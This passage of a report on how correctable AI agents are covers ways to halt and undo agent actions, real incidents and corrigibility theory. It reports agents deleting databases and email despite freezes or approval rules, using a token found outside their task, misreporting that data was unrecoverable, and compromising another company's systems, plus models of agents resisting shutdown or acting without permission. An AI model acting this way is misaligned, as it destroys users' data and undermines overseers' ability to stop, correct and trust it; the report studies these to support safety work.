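Sahoo's Control Quality Score avoids this by taking the lowest of six measures, each between 0 and 1. Three cover whether an agent interprets orders as intended, responds to corrections and shares the operator's assessment of the situation. The other three cover how much of its irreversibility budget remains, how recently it synchronised with the operator and what fraction of a group of agents is still responsive.

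Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which an adversary feeds false sensor data to a group of eight surveillance drones. The commander orders them to disregard a suspected false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The six measures are then 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. The lowest, 0.58, restricts the drones to reversible actions. The average, 0.78, would have called only for closer monitoring under Sahoo's rules.

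Taking the minimum is too strict when one part can make up for another. Developers who can restore everything the repository agent changes may let it finish before they correct it, so a slow stop control matters little. People who stop an agent before it does any harm have nothing to undo. Noticing a failure is harder to replace because people have to know about it before they can choose a remedy.

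### Perez's four questions about a stop

A stop control does not determine who should use it or when, so Perez asks four questions about any stop: what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies the interruption, and whose knowledge counts. The answers are much less settled for an AI agent than for an escalator or a chemical plant.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
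|---|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? | The whole machine, immediately and usually safely | The process, in stages | Parts of the system, while effects elsewhere persist |
| Who may do it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part |
| On what evidence? | A visible hazard | Thresholds set in advance | Mostly the regulated company's own judgment, based on evidence the agent may corrupt |
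| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | That of certified experts and officials | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

These questions are part of why *D*, the time to decide, can be long even when the technical stop is fast. An employee might see that an agent is misbehaving but lack permission to stop it, while the manager who has permission wants more evidence.

Good answers to all four questions do not guarantee that anyone will act. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. The hazard was visible and anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without doing so, and he died ten days later.

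### How correctability differs from related ideas

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. They define control as operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures, such as restricting it to a sandbox or preparing a shutdown procedure. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid them. Both are things people do, whereas correctability is what a deployment configuration allows them to do. Correctability covers halting an agent, which is a form of control, and reversing a fraudulent bank transaction afterwards, which is a form of oversight. It doesn't cover controls that only limit the size of a mistake, such as a cap of $100 per transfer, which doesn't help anyone recover the $100.

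Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervenability" for temporary changes to what an automated system does, after which the system takes over again. A driver might pause automatic parking while children pass, or steer briefly by hand to avoid the ground around a tree. Intervenability is narrower than correctability because Herrmann excludes emergency shutdowns and lasting changes to the system. People may also intervene when nothing has failed. A plant operator could ignore an alert about a pump to test whether the prediction is reliable.

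Meaningful human control is a central idea in debates about autonomous weapons. In a 2018 account, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two requirements for it. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and people must be able to trace its actions back to at least one person who helped design or operate it. A system can meet the second requirement even if nobody can stop it. For example, a commander may be fully responsible for launching a missile that no one can recall. Sahoo argues that participants in the international debate largely agree on the principle but have made far less progress on how to achieve it.

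Collingridge called decisions "corrigible", but AI safety researchers use "corrigibility" to mean an agent's disposition not to resist, evade or manipulate correction and shutdown. This disposition is the compliance part of correctability. Even if the payments agent obeyed every order to stop, its completed transfers would still be final. People may also find it easy to correct an uncooperative agent if it is too weak to get around their controls. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a superintelligent agent would not be too weak, so correcting it would depend on its accepting constraints it could overcome.

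### Three hard cases

Stopping an agent does not always undo the harm it has caused. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Even after the agent is halted, the plants take days to regain their capacity. Real cases are usually smaller. Wang and colleagues describe a user who could not stop an agent from her phone and had permanently lost more than 200 emails by the time she ended the process at her computer. Another agent, testing what it could do in a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. There is no good yes-or-no answer to whether such agents are correctable, but people can still rate separately how well an agent can be halted and how well its effects can be undone.

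**Only the developer can halt the system.** In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a classifier to block a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic could therefore halt and change the models. A business that had built an agent on one of them could switch off its own agent but could not withdraw the model worldwide or retrain it.

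A person near the danger may have even less power. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. The owner's ability to stop the oven remotely does not help the child. It is therefore incomplete to call an agent correctable without specifying who can correct it.

**Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.** The weights are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and anyone who downloads them can run it. Manheim and Homewood note that developers generally have no oversight of such a model when others deploy it, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

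An agent built on those weights may still be easy to correct. If the repository agent used a downloaded model, the agent's developers could halt it, restore the files and change its permissions as before. They could also keep using the model if its original developer went out of business. The released model and the deployed agent therefore need separate ratings.

### An illustrative ordering of the four agents

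No published scale appears to rank AI agents by correctability alone. Waghmare and Sufi's five classes, from R0 to R4, rate individual actions by whether people can undo them. Sahoo's score tracks human control during a military mission and includes whether the agent understands its orders. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) grade released versions of agents on eight levels, but they assess 40 capabilities, many of them unrelated to correction, such as protecting secrets. They also note that the international standard ISO/IEC 25059 lists user controllability and intervenability as qualities of AI systems without defining levels for them.

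The ordering below is this report's own untested illustration. It ranks each configuration by its worst plausible failure from the point of view of the people who run the agent, and it assumes the agent complies. Higher levels are harder to correct.

| Level | What people can do about the worst plausible failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discard the output before it affects anything | Suggestion agent |
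| 2 | Notice the failure in time and restore the earlier state | Repository agent |
| 3 | Halt the agent before most of the harm, or compensate for what they cannot undo | None of the four |
| 4 | Prevent further harm, but not repair the harm already done | Payments agent |
| 5 | Neither halt the agent in time nor repair the harm | Overnight agent |

The payments agent ranks below the overnight agent because it stops before every transfer, so an approver who misses one wrong account number loses only one payment. The ordering is therefore not fully independent of decision authority, because the approval step that reduces the agent's authority also limits how much harm can accumulate.

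Small configuration changes can move an agent several levels. If the overnight agent's credentials did not include access to the backups, engineers might be able to restore everything in the morning, which would put the agent at level 2. A one-hour cancellation period would lower the payments agent's level only if someone checked the transfers within the hour. The repository agent would move up to level 4 if it could release its code to customers and a faulty release could destroy their data.

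The ordering also doesn't account for how serious a failure is. A $10 transfer that can't be reversed ranks above a reversible edit that disables a hospital's software for an hour. Anyone using such a scale would therefore need to assess severity separately, as Waghmare and Sufi recommend for their classes.

Assessors might also disagree about an agent's level. Sufi used AI suggestions to rate 148 tools that already had a draft reversibility class. The new rating matched the draft for only 75 and was higher for 67. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders had already seen the result. Assessors rating a whole agent would have to make such assumptions for every tool the agent can use.

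## Stopping a running agent and undoing what it did

To delete a file or send a payment, a language model has to produce text requesting the action, which an ordinary program then carries out using the passwords and connections it holds. As Perez points out, people can therefore halt an agent by acting on that program, whatever the model produces. They can do so in several places, but each kind of stop can leave something running, and none undoes what the agent has already done.

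### Ways to halt an agent

The most direct way to stop an agent is to end its process, the running copy of its program on a particular computer. An operating system can end a process without any action by the program. An operator can instead revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other services. The agent may then keep running, but those services reject its requests.

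Operators can also take away a single tool. Safin and Balta describe a more selective measure called fencing, in which the tool checks each request and rejects certain targets or values. A fenced payment tool could accept transfers to known suppliers and refuse all others. Fencing works even if the model keeps sending forbidden requests, because the check is in the tool, not in the model's instructions. Whoever runs the servers can also shut them down or disconnect them from the network, but this halts any other service that depends on them.

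| Type of stop | What it halts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | One running copy of the agent | Other copies, scheduled jobs and requests already sent |
| Revoking credentials | Access through those credentials | Access through any others the agent can find |
| Removing or fencing a tool | One kind of action | Actions through other tools, some of which may reach the same data |
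| Shutting down servers or the network | Everything that runs on them | Effects on services elsewhere |

Work left over after a stop is a practical problem for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. According to its release notes, the developers changed session resets in February 2026 so that a reset first aborts any active run and clears queued work, and the user gets an error if the run does not stop in time (OpenClaw, 2026). By September, some interrupted tasks could resume after a restart (OpenClaw, *Release notes*, 2026). This is useful after a power cut, but a user who ended the process to get rid of a bad task might find it running again later.

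Revoking an agent's credentials may also fail to cut off its access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in a file on the user's machine, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the company that hosted the database. Nobody had issued that token for the agent's task, so an engineer who revoked only the credentials meant for the agent would have missed it.

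Sometimes the people who can stop the harm do not control the agent. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, about 700 agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not shut down agents it had not identified.

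### When a stop is dangerous

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

A related standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, permits only categories 0 and 1. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which overrides the machine's other functions. Releasing the stop button must not by itself restart the machine. An agent that resumes its old task as soon as its computer restarts would not meet that last requirement, although neither standard was written for software agents.

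An abrupt stop can cause injury even on simple machines. Perez notes that in an ordinary stop, Washington's escalators slow over up to 60 inches so that riders do not fall, while an emergency stop takes effect at once. A chemical plant needs an ordered shutdown, which engineers design in advance with several layers. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement crosses a threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment handle failures that the earlier layers don't stop.

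The automatic layer often works even if it loses power or its signal, because that loss itself moves the plant towards the safe state. Some credentials also fail safely. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens, so an agent's access ends unless something renews it. But a software safety layer can itself fail or be attacked. In 2017, investigators found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

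The three categories apply fairly well to agents. Ending a process without warning resembles category 0. If the repository agent is halfway through renaming a function across 40 files, the code may no longer run. In a controlled stop, as in category 1, the agent would finish or reverse its current change and cancel its queued jobs before losing its access. Pausing the agent but leaving its credentials active resembles category 2. This preserves its working state for an investigation, but the agent can act again if someone or something resumes it.

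Which stop is safer depends on how fast the agent is causing harm. A controlled stop that takes two minutes is sensible for the half-finished renaming. But if an agent is permanently deleting customer records, it will delete more of them in those two minutes, which is probably worse than leaving the job half-finished.

### Tight coupling and Knight Capital

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished tightly coupled systems, which leave people little time to recover from a failure, from loosely coupled ones. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed and must happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack in time, materials or staff. People usually cannot improvise a substitute during a failure, so designers have to provide buffers beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or find another way to reach the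 goal. Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected, and in that sense normal, in tightly coupled systems whose interactions are too complex for operators to follow.

Stock trading in 2012 was tightly coupled, as a failure at the broker Knight Capital showed on August 1 of that year. Knight's router, SMARS, was conventional automated software that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describe the failure in detail.

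Knight had updated the software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the other one. The new code reused a marker in customers' orders that had once activated a function called Power Peg. The marker started the new function on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer counted how many shares it had traded. So that server kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

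Knight had a chance to notice this failure before it began. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Deciding what to do also took time. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account held trades from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The account had a $2 million limit that was not linked to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but none that covered this failure.

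Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Customers' orders still carried the reused marker, so those servers began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. The rollback did harm because the incoming orders had changed and the old code misinterpreted them, though returning to an earlier version is often a safe response to a faulty update.

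Disconnecting sooner would have saved most of the money. Popper (2012), in the *New York Times*, put the cost at about $10 million a minute, based on Knight's first estimate of a $440 million loss. If the losses had built up evenly, which is only a rough assumption, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

Knight could get very few of the trades cancelled. IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market* reported that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of about 148 affected stocks. Knight wanted to cancel more, but the SEC held to rules that prevented it, according to the advocacy group Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Cancelling a trade also takes it away from the other party, who may have acted on it since. Knight instead had to sell the shares it had bought by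 accident, which removed the unwanted positions but did not recover the lost money.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to review its systems. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

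At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Ending the agent's process after the request arrived would not have stopped the deletion, because Railway's software was carrying it out.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that he alerted Railway within ten minutes. The newest backup he could use was three months old, and after 30 hours he still did not have the lost data. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses, so its customers were also without their records during that time.

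The same deletion would have been easy to undo if someone had ordered it through Railway's website. Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume, a unit of stored data, there had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same request through Railway's API, the interface for software, Railway deleted the volume immediately. In Perrow's terms, Railway offered a loosely coupled deletion to people and a tightly coupled one to programs, which make requests much faster than people do.

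Railway regarded API deletions as permanent. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume earlier that April, that the 48-hour window did not apply and the deletion was permanent. The agent also called deleting a database volume irreversible in a written explanation that Crane published.

Both assessments proved wrong for PocketOS. Railway also stores "disaster backups" at a separate site for events such as hardware failure, and it recovered the database. Tom's Hardware also reported that the company got its data back. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website. Still, neither the agent nor the customer could have relied on a recovery at the time, and it did not make up for the working hours PocketOS's customers had lost.

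Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions. It also delays deleting backups, so one request no longer erases both the data and its backups at once.

### Stop messages and verbal freezes

The previous section mentioned a user who could not use her phone to stop an agent from deleting her inbox. She was Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort. She had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but in February 2026 it began deleting messages without asking. Fortune (2026) quotes her account of running to her Mac mini, which hosted the agent, to stop it.

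According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses an earlier conversation to fit within the amount of text a model can handle at once. The requirement that she approve deletions existed only as a sentence in that conversation. If the email tool had refused to delete anything without her consent, compaction could not have removed the requirement.

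Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue tries to stop the agent while it runs commands to "trash" old emails. In one of her replies, she asks what it is doing. Asking this might help a person decide whether to halt an agent, but the agent keeps working in the meantime.

Even an explicit order to stop works only if the software recognises it. In a test version from about a day after Willison's post, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of phrases that abort a run. It added "please stop", "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages, and it began accepting punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my emails" would presumably not count. An escalator's stop button avoids this problem because it does not have to interpret what the person wants.

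Wang and colleagues recorded Yue's emails as permanently lost, but they may have been recoverable. The commands in the screenshot refer to trashing emails, and Gmail normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days. Yue could probably have restored them unless the agent also emptied the trash. She did not mention in her post whether she restored them.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit also ignored an instruction in its conversation. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur testing the product, had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Wang and colleagues quote its admission that it had acted without permission during the freeze. Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete, so he could not stop it.

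The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding data he could have restored. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a program would not have access to live data. This separation does not depend on the model following an instruction, as a freeze that exists only as text does.

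The agents at Replit and PocketOS both made recovery seem less likely than it was. Two cases do not establish a pattern, but they show why an agent's account of what is recoverable is weak evidence. An agent often sees only the result of its own command and may have no information about a hosting company's snapshots. It can explain the loss fluently without having checked whether the data can be recovered.

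### What makes an action reversible

The cases above suggest that whether an agent's action can be undone depends as much on the tool's surroundings as on the tool itself. The PocketOS agent sent one command, and whether it could be undone depended on the route the command took and on copies that the agent had no information about.

**Version control** preserves earlier versions of the files it tracks. In Git, the most widely used system, a developer can usually restore any file from an earlier commit, which is a saved version of the project. Git does not save uncommitted changes or untracked files, which are files that nobody has added to Git. If the repository agent runs a command that deletes untracked files, the developer may be unable to recover them. An agent that commits before every risky step is easier to correct than one that commits once at the end of the day, even if both make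 the same edits.

**Staging** keeps an action provisional until someone or something makes it final. In Safin and Balta's version, write staging, the agent creates a draft record, which people can discard without affecting the official one. The official system must support drafts, or developers must build a separate layer that does, which adds delay. Railway stages changes to a project. The user sees a list of all pending changes and can remove any of them before deploying the rest.

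Safin and Balta considered but did not use write staging for an agent that sorts a public body's incoming mail and emails each item to the responsible department. They classed the emails as reversible because the recipients could correct a misdirected item. Under Waghmare and Sufi's stricter test, described in the previous section, no email is exactly reversible once an outsider has seen it. The two views are compatible if only colleagues who can forward the message receive it, but an email to the wrong citizen could disclose private information that nobody can take back.

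With **delayed execution**, a system accepts a command immediately but carries it out later. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the PocketOS incident, describes how this works for a stored volume. Railway's software marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, the software removes the mark and restores the volume; otherwise it destroys the data on the physical disk. An error during this process cancels the scheduled deletion, so a fault in the software tends to preserve the data.

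The code that starts the process has the opposite default. If a request does not ask for a delay, or lacks details such as the user's identity, the volume is deleted immediately. Such a delay protects against an agent only if every way of taking the action is subject to it.

**Compensating transactions** offset actions that can't simply be reversed. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the method in 1987, calling it "sagas". It splits a long task into steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't find a rental car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer may still have to pay a cancellation fee. Knight's sale of its unwanted shares was also a compensating action, and its cost shows how far compensation can fall short of undoing the original action.

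None of these protections applied in late 2025, when a user asked the agent in Google's programming tool Antigravity to clear a project's cache, a store of temporary files. The agent instead ran a Windows deletion command on the top level of the user's D: drive. The command bypasses the Recycle Bin, and the agent had added an option that suppresses the request for confirmation. The agent apologised and suggested data-recovery software, but the program the user tried did not recover his photos and videos.

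Deleting the same files in the file manager would usually have moved them to the Recycle Bin. The agent had about as much decision authority as the repository agent, but its command deleted files that had no version history. Data-recovery software was a poor substitute for an undo, because it works only while the deleted contents remain on the disk.

Backups can also cover one kind of deletion and miss another, even when both look like a lost database to the customer. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables from inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that the two situations were very different. Railway had a snapshot it could use when someone deleted a whole volume, but a command inside the database leaves the volume in place and changes its contents.

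According to Railway's documentation, restoring a backup removes any newer backups, so someone who picks too old a version may lose better ones. Railway reduces this risk by staging the restoration for review and keeping the previous volume. It also lets users restore data to a chosen moment, which helps when a mistake happened between two backups.

### Research on rollback for agents

Researchers have begun to build such protections into the software around agents, instead of relying on each service to provide them. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair, and another reverses the repair if it fails. The system's safety rule, transactional no-regression, requires that an attempted repair never leave the service worse off than before. If the service is worse after a limited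 number of commands, the system undoes them and tries something else.

STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two collections of simulated cloud failures. An undo can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, because the agent can try repairs that might fail. However, the safety rule depends on the strong assumptions that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every command has an undo that faithfully restores the earlier state. At Knight Capital, the attempted rollback did restore the earlier code, but this was no longer a safe state.

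In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) used a simpler design for agents that run commands on a computer. The software takes a snapshot of the file system before each action, blocks commands that look dangerous under a set of rules, and restores the snapshot if an action fails. In Yan's tests, the software blocked all high-risk commands and restored the files after every failed action. The protection added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5%, to each action. A snapshot would probably have saved the Antigravity user's photos if it had covered the D: drive, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose data was on another company's servers.

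*Atomix* (Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) presents software for handling agents' actions that affect outside services. Where possible, the software delays the effects until it is safe to make them final. It records the effects it cannot delay, and runs a compensating action if the agent has to abandon the task. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into agents' tasks, retrying with these protections increased the share of tasks that succeeded. Developers have to supply a compensating action for each tool, and some tools have none.

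These three systems mostly respond to failures that software can detect, such as an error message or an unresponsive service. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may receive a message that the command succeeded. The snapshot then helps only if a person notices the mistake while the snapshot still exists.

### Measuring irreversibility

Most of the schemes described so far sort actions into a few classes. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind instead proposed a numerical measure to discourage agents from causing damage that their goals did not mention, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The measure compares the situations an agent could still bring about after an action with those it could have brought about if it had done nothing.

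The reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*, written *R*(*x*, *y*), is a number between 0 and 1. If the shortest route takes *n* steps, then *R*(*x*, *y*) = *γⁿ*, where *γ* is slightly below 1, so states that take more steps to reach score lower. If there is no route, *R*(*x*, *y*) is 0. This formula applies in a predictable environment; where chance plays a part, the measure uses an average.

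The penalty for being in state *s*, compared with a baseline state *b*, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *y*) − *R*(*s*, *y*), 0)

Here *S* is the set of all states, |*S*| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state *y* in *S*. States that become easier to reach do not reduce the penalty.

Suppose a single file can be in its folder, in the trash or permanently deleted. Moving it to the trash, restoring it and deleting it permanently each take one step, and a permanently deleted file can't be recovered. The baseline is the file in its folder, and *γ* is 0.9.

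| Current state | Reachability of "in folder" | Reachability of "in trash" | Reachability of "gone" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In folder | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| In trash | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

If the agent moves the file to the trash, the only loss is that the original state is one step away, so the penalty is (1 − 0.9)/3, or about 0.03. If the agent deletes the file permanently, the other two states become unreachable and the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63.

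Suppose the file can be restored from a backup in five steps. The reachability of the folder from "gone" rises from 0 to 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and that of the trash rises to 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The penalty for the same deletion falls to about 0.26. The agent's command has not changed, so the whole difference comes from the backup.

A penalty for side effects depends on the baseline used to measure them. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent might try to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, such as a person eating their lunch. Comparing with what would have happened had the agent never acted avoids this, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent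 can lower its penalty by putting the vase back. Their preferred version compares each action only with doing nothing at that step, which removes this incentive. In small simulated worlds, it avoided both problems.

The measure has several weaknesses as a way of ranking real agents. It treats all states as equally important, so a lost temporary file can count as much as a lost wedding photo unless someone adds weights. It also measures what the agent could still reach, whereas correctability concerns what people could restore. Listing every state is practical in a simulated room but not in a company's computer systems, so any calculation there would be approximate. The result also depends on knowing every way to undo a change. An assessor at PocketOS who had not heard of Railway's disaster backups would have scored the deletion as permanent.

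## Whether the agent accepts being corrected

Ending a process or revoking a credential halts an agent only if it cannot restart itself, copy itself elsewhere or find another credential. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that has no information about its off switch and no way to protect itself from being switched off, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent can interfere with its off switch, the outcome also depends on its corrigibility, the compliance part of correctability.

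### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

An agent can avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, it won't deliver the coffee. If the robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, it therefore has a reason to keep people away from the switch. Similar reasoning applies to many other goals. Here, "goal" and "preference" describe patterns in an agent's behavior and need not imply that it wants anything.

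The argument also covers attempts to change an agent's goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that an agent will usually achieve less of its current goal if programmers replace that goal. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, even if it knows the programmers gave it the wrong goal by mistake.

However, an agent may have several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that staying switched on can help with one goal and conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. Whether the coffee robot resists shutdown then depends on how much weight each goal has. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to a formal argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown. It argues that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what happens under most possible sets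 of values, and that developers do not choose an agent's values at random.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets four conditions. It tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other agents. They then studied a simpler case, an agent with a shutdown button. They listed five requirements for its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for the agent:

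1. The agent has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work well. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal work. If shutting down earns 3 points, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it earns 15, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

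Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference adjusts the reward for shutting down so that it always equals the reward the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. The agent then gains nothing by using resources to change the chance of a press. But the adjustment also compensates the agent whether or not the software it writes shuts down when the button is pressed. The agent therefore gains nothing by making sure that it does, which breaks the fourth requirement.

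The method can also reward an agent for arranging its own shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The adjusted reward is based on the unpressed case, so the agent then expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

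### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modeled a robot that can have a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting is useful because the robot learns about what the person values from their choice.

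Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to a perfect overseer, who blocks the action whenever it is bad: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

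0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

With an error rate of 20%, deferring is worth 3.2 and is still the best option. Once *e* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, deferring has a negative value, so the robot does better to switch itself off.

A robot that switches itself off may be inconvenient, but it is not dangerous. A more confident robot is a bigger problem, because its best alternative to deferring is to act without permission. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the robot's estimate of how likely the action is to be good.

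| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% | Acts without permission |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | Acts without permission |

If the robot is certain that it knows what the person wants, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Not deferring is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot whose 99% confidence is misplaced would bypass an overseer who is right 95% of the time and might have caught the error.

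Corrigibility can therefore depend on how good the overseer is as well as on the agent. If the payments agent worked like this robot, an approver who stopped reading the requests would weaken both the approval step and the agent's reason to respect it. The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, and those errors do less harm.

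An agent that is uncertain about what people value may also resist some corrections. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might investigate which drugs produce the most satisfaction, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The agent is uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

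### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for bringing in boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone switches it off and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

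Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard way of learning from rewards, has this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced that action. Interruptions therefore distort Sarsa's estimates, though a small change to the method fixes this.

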